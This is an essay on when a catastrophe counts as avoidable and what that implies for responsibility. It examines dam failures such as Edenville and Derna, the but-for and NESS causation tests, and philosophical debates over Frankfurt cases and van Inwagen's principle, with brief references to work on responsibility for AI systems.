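# Avoidability as a test of responsibility for catastrophes, and its application to AI

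## What it means to say a catastrophe could have been avoided

After a disaster, people often say that it could have been avoided. They usually mean that the flood or epidemic would not have happened if a certain official, company or government had acted earlier or differently, and that this party is therefore responsible for it. Lawyers and philosophers have long disagreed about whether the second claim follows from the first. People now make the same inference about the firms that build artificial intelligence and the governments that supervise them, although most of the catastrophes in question are feared and have not happened.

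An outcome is avoidable for an agent at a given time if some action open to the agent at that time would have prevented it. Calling an outcome avoidable is therefore a counterfactual claim, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different.

Suppose an inspector is due to visit an earth dam in March but skips the visit. In May, after heavy rain, the dam gives way and floods the town below. People in the town say the flood could have been avoided.

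### The five parts of the claim

The townspeople's full claim is that the inspector could have made the visit in March, and that the dam would then very probably not have flooded the town. This claim has an agent, a time, an alternative, an outcome and a probability. Changing one part may change the verdict. If the agent is the inspector's employer, the alternative might be hiring a second inspector. If the time is the night of the storm, it is too late to mend the dam, and the only useful alternative is to get people out, which would save lives but not houses.

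People who say a catastrophe could have been avoided often describe only part of what would have had to happen differently. A visit to the dam would not have been enough, because the inspector would also have had to notice a fault, report it, and persuade an owner with enough money to repair it by May. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives a similar example: someone destroys the life preserver on a seagoing tug, and a crewman falls overboard and drowns. Whether anyone would have thought to throw the preserver, and thrown it far enough, is a hard question of fact. We also have to decide what we mean by the preserver not being destroyed, since the alternative could be a preserver ready on its hook or one that the heavy seas had already wrecked.

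The usual definition of harm compares how a person fared with how she would have fared had the agent not acted. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) proposes a mathematical definition that replaces "not acted" with a default action, which the user of the definition must specify. The default might be a placebo if the question is whether a drug did harm, or standard clinical practice if the question is whether a doctor was negligent.

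They also illustrate why the probability belongs in the claim, using a hypothetical disease that kills half of all untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. A second cures 80 per cent and kills the remaining 20 per cent. Either way, 20 per cent of treated patients die. But everyone who dies after the first treatment would have died without it, while half of those who die after the second would have lived if the doctor had done nothing. The treatments differ in their probability of necessity, which is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the act, given that both did occur. If X is the treatment and Y is the death, this is P(no Y if no X | X and Y), which is zero for the first treatment and one half for the second.

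Public claims are seldom this complete. In September 2023 a storm burst two dams above the Libyan city of Derna, and the flood killed at least 4,000 people, as counted that week. Petteri Taalas, the head of the World Meteorological Organization, told reporters that with working warnings and emergency services "we could have avoided most of the human casualties", according to VOA's *UN: Most Flood Casualties in Libya Could Have Been Avoided* (2023). Taalas gave an outcome (most of the deaths) and an alternative (a warning, then an evacuation), but he named the agent only as "they" and gave no probability or time by which anyone had to act.

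Taalas may well have been right that the deaths could have been avoided, but he did not say who could have avoided them, so his statement gives no basis for holding anyone responsible. The omission matters a good deal because Libya's meteorological centre had issued warnings 72 hours ahead and emailed the authorities to urge preventive measures. Taalas's organisation said it was unclear whether the warnings had spread any further. The failure might therefore lie with the forecasters, with the officials who received the emails, or with the parties to the conflict that had wrecked the country's observing network.

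### Three questions inside "avoidable"

A complete claim that a catastrophe was avoidable can still mislead, because "avoidable" conflates whether the alternative would have worked, whether the agent could have taken it, and whether the agent knew, or should have known, to take it.

Edenville Dam in Michigan, which failed on 19 May 2020, shows how far apart the answers can be. The five engineers who investigated for the federal regulator, France, Alvi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Failures of Edenville and Sanford Dams*, traced the collapse to static liquefaction, a sudden loss of strength in loose, saturated sand. The builders had left that sand loose in the 1920s, against their own specifications. On the day of the failure the lake stood about 5.5 feet above its normal level and about 3 feet above its previous record. The investigators then went through what people could have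 done differently, and they graded their confidence each time. Three of their alternatives look like this:

| Alternative | Would it have worked? | Was the agent able to do it? | Did the agent know to do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators open the gates fully during the flood | Uncertain: the lake would have peaked about 1 foot lower | Only with a lifting frame that might have injured them or damaged the gates | Yes: plans to fix the hoists were in hand for late 2020 |
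| Owners flatten or buttress the slope that failed | Likely | Yes: they could afford it and had done it elsewhere on the dam | No: nobody had analysed that stretch |
| Owners enlarge the spillway years earlier | Almost certainly | No: it would have cost $5 million to $10 million, more than the power revenue could support | Yes: engineers had known since 1978 that it was too small for an extreme flood |

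No row has a clear yes in every column. Someone who wants to blame the owners can cite the spillway to show that "it would have worked" and the slope to show that "they could afford it". Together these will seem to make a complete case, even though neither measure clearly meets every condition.

The answers also depend on which agent is considered. The owners could not pay for a spillway, but the lakes had brought the surrounding counties higher tax revenue and the lakefront residents higher property values, and neither group had contributed to the upkeep of the dams. France and colleagues thought that public ownership would have brought in enough money if it had begun many years earlier.

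The slope's entry under knowledge is the most arguable in the table. Nobody recognised the weakness, but test borings had consistently shown loose sand, and for years the people in charge went on believing that the builders had compacted it. Anyone judging today whether the people in charge should have known has to allow for hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable after learning that it happened.

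France and colleagues called the failures "foreseeable and preventable", and on the next page of their summary they wrote that nobody could reasonably attribute the failure to any one individual, group or organisation. The two statements are compatible if "preventable" means preventable by some combination of people over most of a century. Their explanation was that every party had acted rationally given its incentives, inside a system that set the parties against each other. This is fair as engineering history but weaker as a moral defence, because people can respond rationally to their incentives and still be at fault.

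An inspector who skipped a visit to Edenville might not have changed the outcome. France and colleagues warned that physical inspections alone are not enough to identify risks, and no water appeared on the ground below the dam until just before it failed. Even a conscientious inspector might have walked the embankment that spring and judged it safe.

### Responsible in what sense

Suppose, though, that the visit would have saved the town, and that the inspector could have gone and knew he should. Then he is responsible, but "responsible" has several meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them using a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

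Causal responsibility means being a cause of what happened, though not necessarily the main one, and a rainstorm can have it. Moral blame requires more: on Porter and colleagues' account, the agent must have caused the outcome, had a practical choice not to, been able to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of a duty or a general standard of care. Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation. In negligence, the branch of law most likely to apply to the inspector, the claimant must show that the inspector owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the duty covered. Role-responsibility, another of the senses Hart distinguished, consists of the tasks and duties that come with a job, and the inspector had it before anything went wrong. A duty to repair is an obligation to make good the loss. It is distinct from all of these,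 although courts often impose it along with liability.

An agent can bear one kind of responsibility without the others. A child can cause a fire but be too young to blame. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect. He caused it, but he can justifiably reject blame for it. An insurer may owe money for a town's ruined houses without having caused the damage.

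Courts can also treat avoidability and fault separately. Three days after Hurricane Harvey struck in 2017, the US Army Corps of Engineers opened the gates of two Houston reservoirs. In April 2026, Judge Loren Smith found that the releases had flooded the test properties downstream more than keeping the gates closed would have, according to KEDT's *Judge rules federal operator caused excessive damage to downstream homeowners* (2026). The homeowners had sued under the constitutional rule that the government must pay when it takes private property for public use. Such a claim does not require carelessness, so the government can owe compensation even for a decision that a sensible engineer might have defended.

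The Edenville dam case had the opposite outcome for the state of Michigan in the same month. Thousands of residents had sued over state regulators' decisions. AP (2026) reported that Judge James Redford cleared the state, citing experts who thought a lower lake was unlikely to have prevented the disaster. Lee Mueller, who controlled the company that owned the dam, had faced a $120 million judgment since 2023 for damage to fisheries and mussels. He filed for bankruptcy protection, so his liability did not guarantee that he would repair anything.

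### The but-for test, and where it breaks

The experts Redford cited were addressing a question that courts ask in almost every case about harm. Under the but-for test, an act or omission caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. If a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist who would otherwise have crossed safely, he caused her injury.

The test gives strange results in cases of overdetermination, where each of several causes was enough to produce the outcome. If two people light separate fires that reach a house at the same moment, and either fire alone would have destroyed it, then the house would still have burned without any one of the fires. By the test, neither arsonist caused the damage. Judges find this absurd and hold both liable. They are just as sure that if one fire arrives early and leaves the other nothing to burn, the early fire destroyed the house,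 even though the house would have burned anyway. Some legal theorists have moved to the NESS test, on which a cause need only be a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome.

The but-for test also counts too many things as causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causation, England's defeat of the Spanish Armada probably required oxygen in the air and timber in Scotland, but nobody would list either among its causes. The problem is much worse for things that did not happen, since under the test the absence of Martian spaceships to help the Armada was also a cause of its defeat.

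### Whose failure to act

Most claims that someone could have avoided a catastrophe are about omissions, and these claims face a real difficulty because many other people also failed to do something that would have prevented it. If an inspector did not visit a dam that later failed, a visit might have saved the town below, but so might a geologist who tested the dam and persuaded people to act. Bernstein's *The Metaphysics of Omissions* gives the standard version of this problem. A gardener fails to water a plant and it dies. The plant would have lived if he had watered it, but also if the Queen of England had. Once we accept the gardener's omission as a cause, we seem bound to accept hers and everybody else's.

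Philosophers have proposed several ways to limit which omissions count as causes. Bernstein's own test is closeness to actuality. The gardener's omission is a cause because a world in which he waters the plant is not very different from ours, whereas a world in which the Queen waters it is. This test handles the easy cases well, but it seems to do worse with an inspector so idle that he was never remotely likely to go. His visit is also a distant possibility, yet his idleness should not excuse him. Sarah McGrath's proposal, which Bernstein also surveys, handles him better. It counts an omission as a cause only if the missing act would normally have prevented the outcome, where "normally" includes what people are supposed to do. The gardener's omission meets this condition because he had promised to water the plant, while the Queen had made no such promise.

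Ordinary speakers seem to agree with McGrath. *Cause by Omission and Norm* (Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard, 2016) described to 58 people an invented ball game in which a player does not warn a teammate, who is then knocked out. When the rules allowed players to talk to each other, 72 per cent said that the silence caused the teammate's exit, compared with 24 per cent when the rules forbade talking, although a warning would have made the same difference in both cases. A second experiment, with 65 people, described a machine that broke down because neither Janet, whose job it was, nor Kate had oiled it. When Kate was the designated backup, 92 per cent called her omission a cause, compared with 21 per cent when she had no such role.

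These results come from small online samples and are evidence about how people use the word "cause". Henne and colleagues acknowledge a rival explanation, which is that people may decide whom they want to blame and then call that person a cause. On either explanation, people consult the norm before they name the cause, so "his failure caused the flood" is not independent evidence that the inspector did wrong, and someone has to establish his duty separately.

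Under Anglo-American law, a person who fails to prevent a harm is usually not liable for it, even when acting would have prevented it. The main exceptions are people with a special status (such as a parent), people who have undertaken the task, and people who created the danger. The inspector undertook the task, but suppose the dam's owner, who also had a duty to keep it safe, would have thrown the inspector's report away unread. Each omission would then have been enough to doom the town. Courts that would hold both arsonists liable mostly find neither the inspector nor the owner liable.

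Opinion is divided on whether people are responsible for a catastrophe that might have happened whatever they did. Some philosophers hold that nobody is responsible for what they could not avoid, so an inspector who skipped a visit is not responsible for a flood that the visit would not have stopped. Others, drawing on cases that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969, hold that people who act for their own reasons can be responsible even for what would have happened anyway. A third view makes responsibility proportional to the lost chance of prevention. If the visit had one chance in five of saving the town, the inspector is responsible for a fifth of the damage. A fourth view holds him responsible because he had a duty to take reasonable measures against the flood and did not, whether or not they would have worked.

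## The view that nobody is responsible for what they could not avoid

The view that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided builds on an excuse that nearly everyone accepts. If someone who has done harm couldn't help it, we usually stop blaming them. Philosophers call the rule behind this excuse the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have acted differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives the example of Kurt, who steals John's lunch in a cafeteria. Most people would blame Kurt, but not if they learned that a bully had coerced him or that a neurological disorder had compelled him.

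A person's chance to avoid an outcome may come well before it happens. In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen (2025) imagines an ambulance driver who hears the address 778 Dowling Street, repeats it back, and drives to 78 Downing Street. The patient dies. The driver had taken so much methamphetamine that he could not remember an unfamiliar address for more than two minutes, so he was almost certainly unable to drive to the right place. He is still responsible, because he took the drug voluntarily and knew what it did to him. Defenders of the principle have long allowed for such cases by tracing responsibility to an earlier choice that the person could have made differently.

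### From acts to outcomes

In 1978 van Inwagen proposed a principle that fits catastrophes better than the principle of alternative possibilities does, because it covers what happens rather than what people do. Under his principle, a person is responsible for an event only if he could have prevented it. *Reply to van Inwagen* quotes another version, for facts, under which an agent is responsible for a fact only if he was once able to act so that it would not have been a fact. The word "once" makes the ambulance driver's earlier decision to take the drug relevant.

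Michael Otsuka (1998), in *Incompatibilism and the avoidability of blame*, was inclined to accept that Harry Frankfurt's cases refute the principle of alternative possibilities, and he proposed replacing it with a principle of avoidable blame. Under this principle, a person is blameworthy for an act only if she could instead have behaved in a way for which she would have been entirely blameless. That alternative must have been under her voluntary control, so it is not enough that she could have had a seizure instead.

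These principles give different answers about an inspector who skipped a visit that would not have saved the town from a flood. He could have gone, and going would have been blameless, so neither the principle of alternative possibilities nor Otsuka's principle excuses him for staying away. But he could not have prevented the flood, so van Inwagen's principle clears him of responsibility for it. People who say that a disaster would have happened anyway rely on something like van Inwagen's principle, which needs more defending than the other two.

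### The argument from fairness

The simplest argument for all these principles is that it is unfair to blame people for what they could not avoid. In the philosopher David Widerker's version, the accused may ask what he should have done instead. If Maggie blames Trent for coughing loudly during her lecture when a bug has flown into his mouth, she has no good answer. An official blamed for a flood can ask the same question, and his accusers also seem to have no good answer if no measure anyone can name would have kept the town from flooding.

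The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts the conclusion. Someone who doubts that blame requires alternatives will also doubt that *fair* blame requires them. Defenders have therefore looked for a premise their opponents already accept, usually that "ought" implies "can". If Kristin is blameworthy for robbing a bank, she ought not to have robbed it, and if she ought not to have robbed it, she could have refrained. Copp (1997), in *Defending the principle of alternate possibilities*, uses this maxim to defend the principle against Frankfurt, but only as a principle about blame. The argument is harder to extend to praise, since people who do something praiseworthy have already acted as they should.

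Van Inwagen uses advice to argue for the same link. Henry has promised to feed a friend's cat, but he goes away instead and the cat starves. If the cat's death is Henry's fault, there is something he should have done, such as feeding the cat. If he should have fed it, "feed the cat" would have been the right answer had he asked someone what to do. But advice can be right only if the person is able to follow it. It is no use, for example, telling a man with a couple of hundred dollars in the bank to take his date to a restaurant in Paris tonight. So if the death was Henry's fault, he must have been able to act differently.

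Otsuka thinks that blame is justified only when indignation is, and that we are indignant because the offender treated someone badly and knew they didn't have to. If the victim learns that the offender could not have behaved any less badly, indignation is no longer justified, however malicious the offender was. On this account, a person who takes the least bad option she knows of is blameless, so an official who faces only terrible choices in an emergency can still escape blame. The exception is someone whose own culpable choice led to the emergency, like a speeding driver who can no longer stop before a crossing full of schoolchildren.

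I think these are good arguments, but they prove less than the excuse "it would have happened anyway" requires.

They show that a person is to blame only if he could have acted better, and the inspector could have. They don't show that blame also requires that acting better would have prevented the flood. In 2025 van Inwagen himself concludes only that the person was at some point able to act otherwise. Deriving his 1978 principle requires the further premise that people are responsible for an outcome only if acting better would have changed it. Many people find this premise natural, but opponents of the view can reject it without denying that "ought" implies "can".

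### Avoiding a part in the outcome

A weaker version of the view requires only that a person could have avoided *contributing* to the outcome, not that she could have prevented it. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees 2012) develops this version in detail for outcomes that many people bring about together. Its account has three conditions.

The agency condition is that the person chose her action autonomously. This requires only that she can weigh reasons and plan, so someone who gives in to a threat still meets the condition.

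The causal condition is that her action contributed to the outcome according to the NESS test. In an example from an earlier draft, Braham and van Hees (2009) describe three walkers who lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger. Any two could have lifted it, so the rescue did not depend on any one of them. But each walker was a necessary member of a pair strong enough to lift the trunk, so each helped cause the rescue.

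The avoidance condition is that the person had an alternative with a higher "avoidance potential" than what she did. In the draft, an action's avoidance potential is the number of situations in which it would not help to cause the outcome, counting only situations that the other people involved might realistically bring about. The alternative must also be "eligible", meaning that we could reasonably demand it. Suppose an armed carjacker takes a driver's car and uses it in a bank robbery. The driver could have refused to hand it over, but refusing was not eligible, because nobody could reasonably demand that he risk his life.

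A person is responsible for an outcome if her action was one of its causes and she had an eligible alternative with a higher avoidance potential.

Braham and van Hees apply this to a case from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Three employees must decide whether to give up some pay for a safety device. They hold separate votes on whether the danger is serious, whether the device works and whether the loss of pay is bearable. The pay cut goes ahead only if a majority votes yes on each question. Each employee opposes the cut, but for a different reason.

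| Employee | Is the danger serious? | Does the device work? | Is the loss bearable? | If this employee alone had voted no on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No pay cut: the first two questions fail |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No pay cut: the first and last questions fail |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No pay cut: the last two questions fail |
| Actual result | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | The pay cut goes ahead |

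All three chose freely and cast votes that the pay cut needed. Each could have contributed less by voting no on everything, but that option may not have been eligible, since it meant voting against their own beliefs. Pettit thought that outsiders could blame only the group, because every member had opposed the cut. Braham and van Hees reply that he is right if members must vote sincerely, but that all three are responsible if they may vote tactically. They are more reluctant to expect tactical votes on questions of fact, especially from experts, than on questions of value.

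That distinction might make B and C, but not A, responsible for the pay cut. Whether a loss is bearable is arguably a question of value, and either B or C could have stopped the cut by changing their vote on it. A had already voted no on that question, and could have stopped the cut only by misstating a belief about the danger or the device.

Any one of the employees could have stopped the pay cut, so van Inwagen's principle would not excuse them either. But if all three had voted yes on everything, no single vote would have made a difference, and the principle would excuse them all, unless one could have persuaded the others. Braham and van Hees would still hold all three responsible, because each could have avoided contributing to the result by voting no. This makes their account much better suited to catastrophes, which often follow from decisions that no single member of a board or cabinet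 could have reversed.

Braham and van Hees also consider people who say they only followed their incentives. When herders share a pasture, each may profit from adding cattle whatever the others do, and together they ruin the land. Braham and van Hees hold each herder responsible for contributing to the ruin if he could have kept fewer cattle without his family starving. By that standard, the owners of Edenville Dam might be excused for failing to build a spillway they could not afford.

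### Beckers's revision

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, wanted a definition of responsibility precise enough for designers to build into an AI system. He begins with a general schema in which an agent is responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed it could have avoided being responsible by doing something else. As Beckers says, the schema is circular, because its last condition refers to responsibility, which the schema is meant to define. Each theory has to remove the circularity by specifying what the agent must have believed.

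In Beckers's restatement of Braham and van Hees, the agent must have believed that some other action was less likely to *cause* the outcome. Beckers shows that this condition can excuse the wrong person. Two assassins each control one switch, and a bomb explodes if either switch is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the first will turn his switch on. He turns on his own switch, which makes the explosion certain. The first assassin then leaves his switch off, so the second alone causes the explosion.

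Braham and van Hees's condition excuses the second assassin, although he is plainly responsible. Leaving his switch off would have completed one of the circuits through which the first switch works, so leaving it off had a 60 per cent chance of counting as a cause of the explosion, while turning it on had only a 40 per cent chance. The condition excuses him because he chose the action that was less likely to be a cause, even though it raised the chance of an explosion from 60 per cent to 100.

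Beckers repairs this by putting the outcome first. Suppose an agent did a, and a caused the outcome O. On his definition the agent is responsible if, by its own estimate, some alternative a′ met either of these conditions:

- O was less likely after a′, so that P(O | a) > P(O | a′).
- O was equally likely either way, but a′ was less likely than a to be its cause.

The first condition covers the second assassin. The other covers cases like a firing squad, where each of ten marksmen is sure that the rest will shoot. No marksman thinks he can change the prisoner's chances, so nobody would be responsible under a definition based only on the probability of death, which Beckers finds unacceptable. Under his definition, a marksman whose shot helps to kill the prisoner is responsible, because he could have held his fire without making the death more likely.

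Beckers's revision handles these cases well, but it depends on what the agent actually believed. Braham and van Hees avoid this difficulty in their draft by assuming that everyone knows which outcomes follow from which combinations of actions. Real dam owners do not know this. An owner who has never wondered whether his slope is sound may not believe that any other action would be safer, and the revised definition, read literally, would then excuse him because he was incurious.

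### The same reasoning in court

Courts in negligence cases apply the but-for test to the defendant's breach of duty, and the result can be harsh. In the 1960s English case of *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*, a night watchman went to a casualty department vomiting after drinking tea. The doctor on duty did not examine him and sent word that he should see his own doctor. The watchman died of arsenic poisoning. The judge found that the hospital had been negligent, but the man's widow lost, because the antidote would probably not have reached him in time even if the doctor had admitted him.

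German law has a defence of lawful alternative conduct, under which a careless defendant is not liable for a result that careful conduct would also have led to. In 1957 the Federal Court of Justice considered the case of a lorry driver who had overtaken a cyclist too closely. The cyclist, who was very drunk, fell under the wheels and died. The court held that the driver's carelessness had not caused the death in the legal sense, because the cyclist would probably have died the same way even if the driver had kept a proper distance.

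The outcome of the lorry case depends on what we compare the driver's act with. If he had not overtaken at all, the cyclist would have lived, so the overtaking passes a simple but-for test. The defence works only because the comparison is with careful overtaking. The outcome also depends on the standard of proof, because in a German civil case the defendant has to prove that careful conduct would have made no difference, whereas in a criminal case a reasonable doubt is enough to clear him. Japan's Supreme Court reasoned similarly when it cleared the state of liability for the Fukushima nuclear accident.

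The law sometimes judges avoidability by what a reasonable person could have done rather than by what the particular defendant could have done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an emotionally disturbed man who is compelled to kill by a mild provocation. Under criminal law he is guilty of murder because a reasonable person could have ignored the provocation, although morally we might make allowances for his condition.

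### Wrongdoers who are lucky

The main problem with this view is that luck can excuse a wrongdoer. Suppose two inspectors each skip a dam inspection to go fishing, and both dams fail. One dam had a crack that any inspector would have reported in time for a repair, while the other had a weakness that nobody could have seen. On van Inwagen's principle, only the inspector of the cracked dam can be responsible for a flood, although both men did the same thing for the same reason and neither knew whether his visit could have prevented the flood.

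Other people's wrongdoing can produce the same luck. If a dam's inspector was never going to write a report, and its owner would have ignored one, each can argue that he could not have saved the dam alone. This becomes easier for each person to show as more people neglect the dam.

Defenders reply that the lucky wrongdoer is still to blame for his conduct. Beckers describes an assassin who fires a moment too late, so his partner's bullet kills the victim and his own misses. In Beckers's view, the assassin is not responsible for the death, but his act is blameworthy. Otsuka's principle supports the reply, because it makes blame depend on how the person could have behaved, not on what would have followed. Both inspectors could have made their visits, so both are to blame for going fishing.

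As a moral judgement this seems right to many people, and it explains why we can despise the second inspector without blaming him for the flood. But blaming him only for his conduct brings the flood victims no compensation, just as it brought none to the watchman's widow, because negligence law compensates people only for harm that the breach caused. It also does little to deter the next inspector unless his employer or the state punishes missed visits whether or not a dam fails.

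## The view that people can be responsible for what would have happened anyway

We usually excuse someone who gives in to a threat, and we usually say this is because he had no choice. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that this explanation is wrong, because having no choice excuses a person only if it is why he acted as he did. A person who could not have acted differently may therefore still be fully responsible.

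Frankfurt builds up to this with several men called Jones. Each decides to do something for his own reasons. Someone then threatens him with terrible consequences unless he does it, and he does it. The first Jones is so stubborn that he ignores the threat. He is responsible, but he had alternatives, since the threat could not sway him. The second panics, forgets his own decision and acts from fear alone, so he is not responsible. The third takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but he acts on the decision he had already made. Frankfurt thinks we should judge the third Jones as if nobody had threatened him.

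A critic could reply that the third Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty. Frankfurt therefore changes the story to remove even that option:

1. A man called Black wants a fourth Jones to perform a certain act, but would rather not show his hand.
2. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. He is an excellent judge of what Jones is going to decide.
3. If Jones is about to decide on anything else, Black will force him to decide and act as Black wants, by a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with his brain.
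4. Jones decides on his own to perform the act, and Black does nothing.

Jones could not have done anything else, but without Black he would have done the same thing for the same reasons. Frankfurt concludes that Black's presence cannot excuse Jones, because it does not help to explain what he did. He proposes replacing the principle of alternative possibilities with a narrower one, under which a person escapes responsibility if he acted *only* because he had no alternative. Frankfurt includes the word "only" because he thinks people may still be responsible if they acted partly because they had no alternative but also really wanted to do what they did.

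Frankfurt's argument rules out the common excuse that one would have been made to do the same thing anyway. An official who ignores a flood warning because he wants to go home early is responsible for ignoring it, even if he later learns that his minister would have ordered him to. But the argument is about what people do, and it does not by itself show that the official is responsible for the flood.

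### Whether Jones had an alternative after all

Defenders of the principle reply that Jones could have avoided acting *on his own*. In John Martin Fischer's version of the case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, Black has put a device in Jones's brain that will make him vote Republican if he leans towards the Democrat. Jones votes Republican without the device intervening. He could not have avoided that vote, but he could have leaned towards the Democrat, and then the vote would have been Black's doing. Philosophers call such small alternatives "flickers of freedom".

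Frankfurt's allies answer that this flicker is too slight to matter. If the device had taken over, Jones would not have chosen anything, and it is hard to see how the possibility of Black controlling him makes him responsible for what he did freely. Some defenders reply that the alternative does not have to be something Jones does, as long as it shows that nothing determined his choice.

Another objection concerns how Black knows when to step in. He seems to need some earlier sign of what Jones will decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, something had already settled Jones's choice, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee it, Jones could still have decided differently.

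Derk Pereboom tried to answer this objection with the case of Joe, a taxpayer considering an illegal deduction. Joe can decide against it only if a strong moral reason first occurs to him, which could happen at any moment. If one does, a hidden device will make him cheat. None occurs to him, and he cheats on his own. No sign guaranteed his decision, yet he could not have decided to be honest, because the thought he needed would have set off the device. Critics have objected to this case as well, and there is little consensus, according to the Stanford entry.

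This dispute matters less for catastrophes, because the backup is usually another person or company rather than a device in someone's head. If a guard opens a sluice gate and floods a village, and a colleague would have opened it a minute later, the guard still had an alternative in the ordinary sense. He could have left the gate alone, though that would not have saved the village. If Jones is responsible because he could have left the vote to Black's device, as the flicker reply holds, then the guard seems responsible because he could have left the gate to his colleague.

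### Outcomes that nobody could prevent

The guard can still argue that he is responsible for opening the gate but not for the flood. In *The Inevitable*, Fischer and Ravizza (1992) reject that distinction in some cases and accept it in others.

In Fischer and Ravizza's first case, Sam tells his friend Jack that he plans to kill the mayor. Jack approves but worries that Sam will waver, so he secretly puts a device in Sam's brain that will make him go through with it if he does. Sam doesn't waver, and he shoots the mayor without the device acting. Fischer and Ravizza hold him responsible for the shooting and also for the fact that somebody shot and killed the mayor. They ask about this fact because someone might argue that a shooting prompted by the device would have been a different event, and that Sam could therefore have prevented the one that took place. But he could not have prevented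 the mayor from being shot and killed in one of these two ways.

In their second case, Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington. Joan can deflect it to a less crowded part of the city but cannot stop it from hitting the city. If she deflects it, she may be responsible for where it lands, but surely not for the fact that it hits Washington.

Neither Sam nor Joan could have prevented the outcome, so under van Inwagen's principle neither is responsible for it. The philosopher Robert Heinaman had proposed that a person is responsible for an outcome if something she knowingly and intentionally does helps to explain it. Fischer and Ravizza think this would make both Sam and Joan responsible. Their own test is meant to distinguish the two cases by how the outcome came about.

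On this view, an agent has the kind of control that responsibility requires if two conditions are met. First, her way of deciding must respond to reasons, meaning that in some possible situation the same kind of deliberation would lead her to act differently because she had a reason to. Second, the outcome must respond to her act. To test this, we imagine that she acts differently and hold fixed everything else that actually happened, leaving out any event that did not happen but would have started another route to the same outcome. The second condition is met if the outcome then does not occur. To be responsible, she must also not have acted solely because she believed the outcome would happen anyway.

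Sam's case passes the test. We leave out Jack's device because it never switched on, and without the device or Sam's shot, the mayor lives. Joan's case fails because Elizabeth actually launched the missile, which hits Washington whatever Joan does. The result in these cases depends on whether the other cause is already under way or only waiting.

This view seems about right for many disasters. A chemical plant operator who releases poisonous gas cannot excuse himself by saying that a rusty valve would have burst the next day. But if the tank is already leaking and he diverts the gas from a school to an empty warehouse, we would not hold him responsible for the leak.

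The test gives the wrong answer in a third case, which Fischer and Ravizza themselves raise. Charlie and Betty shoot the president at the same moment. Neither knows about the other, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. Betty's shot happened, so if we hold it fixed, the president dies whatever Charlie does. The test would therefore clear Charlie, and by the same reasoning it would clear Betty. Fischer and Ravizza say in a footnote that they designed the test for people acting alone. They suggest that we might have to set Betty's shot aside and ask whether Charlie's belonged to a sequence that was enough to kill the president.

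It is also unclear how to apply the test to omissions. If the inspector who skipped his visit had filed a report, the dam's owner would have thrown it away. We have to decide whether to leave out the owner's act because it never happened. The test may not require this, since throwing away a report would only fail to stop a flood rather than start one.

### The NESS test

Lawyers using the NESS test do something close to setting Betty's shot aside to see whether Charlie's was enough. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, states the test exactly: A caused B if some set of events that all happened was sufficient for B, but would not have been sufficient without A. Wright (1985) worked the test out in detail in *Causation in Tort Law*, but according to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré had already developed a largely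 identical one.

Suppose three factories each release 3 units of waste into a river, and it takes 5 units to kill the river.

| Factories releasing waste | Total waste | Does the river die? |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 9 units | Yes |
| Any two | 6 units | Yes |
| Any one | 3 units | No |

No factory is a but-for cause of the river's death, because the other two would have killed it anyway. But the first factory is a NESS cause, because its waste and the second factory's add up to 6 units, which is enough to kill the river, while the second factory's 3 units alone are not. The same reasoning makes the second and third factories NESS causes too.

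The answer is less clear when the amounts are unequal. Wright discussed two defendants who discharge 15 and 13 units when 14 are enough to cause injury. The first defendant is clearly a cause. If we have to count his 15 units as a single event, the second defendant is not a cause, because the 15 units are enough without his. But if we may count only 4 of the 15, the second defendant is a cause too, because those 4 are enough only when combined with his 13. Halpern suggests that we count all or none of the first defendant's discharge if he could only switch it on or off, and that we may count part of it if he could control the amount. It seems odd, though, that the second defendant's responsibility should depend on how much control the first had over his own discharge.

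The most familiar objection to the NESS test concerns backup causes that never take effect. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots Pamela dead before the poison can act. David obviously killed her. Yet the test seems to imply that Claire killed her too, because the poisoning and the drinking both happened and together seem sufficient for her death, while the drinking alone is not sufficient.

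Wright replied that the poisoned tea would be a cause only if Pamela "drank the tea and was alive when the poison took effect", and she was not alive then. Halpern doubts that this helps. If Pamela drinks the poison, she dies whether or not she is still alive when it takes effect, so the poisoning and the drinking look sufficient without the extra condition. It is also hard to know where to stop adding conditions. We might also have to say that Pamela was not immune to the poison and that nobody gave her an antidote.

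In his defence, Wright argues that "sufficient" has to mean *causally* sufficient, a view he develops in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001). In *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability*, he identifies the core sense of causation with what happens in accordance with the laws of nature. On this reading the poison did not contribute, because the process by which it kills people was never completed in Pamela. Halpern objects that Wright does not define a causal law or explain when one is relevant. If a patient dies after taking a new heart drug, we cannot apply the test until we know whether the drug can kill someone in his condition.

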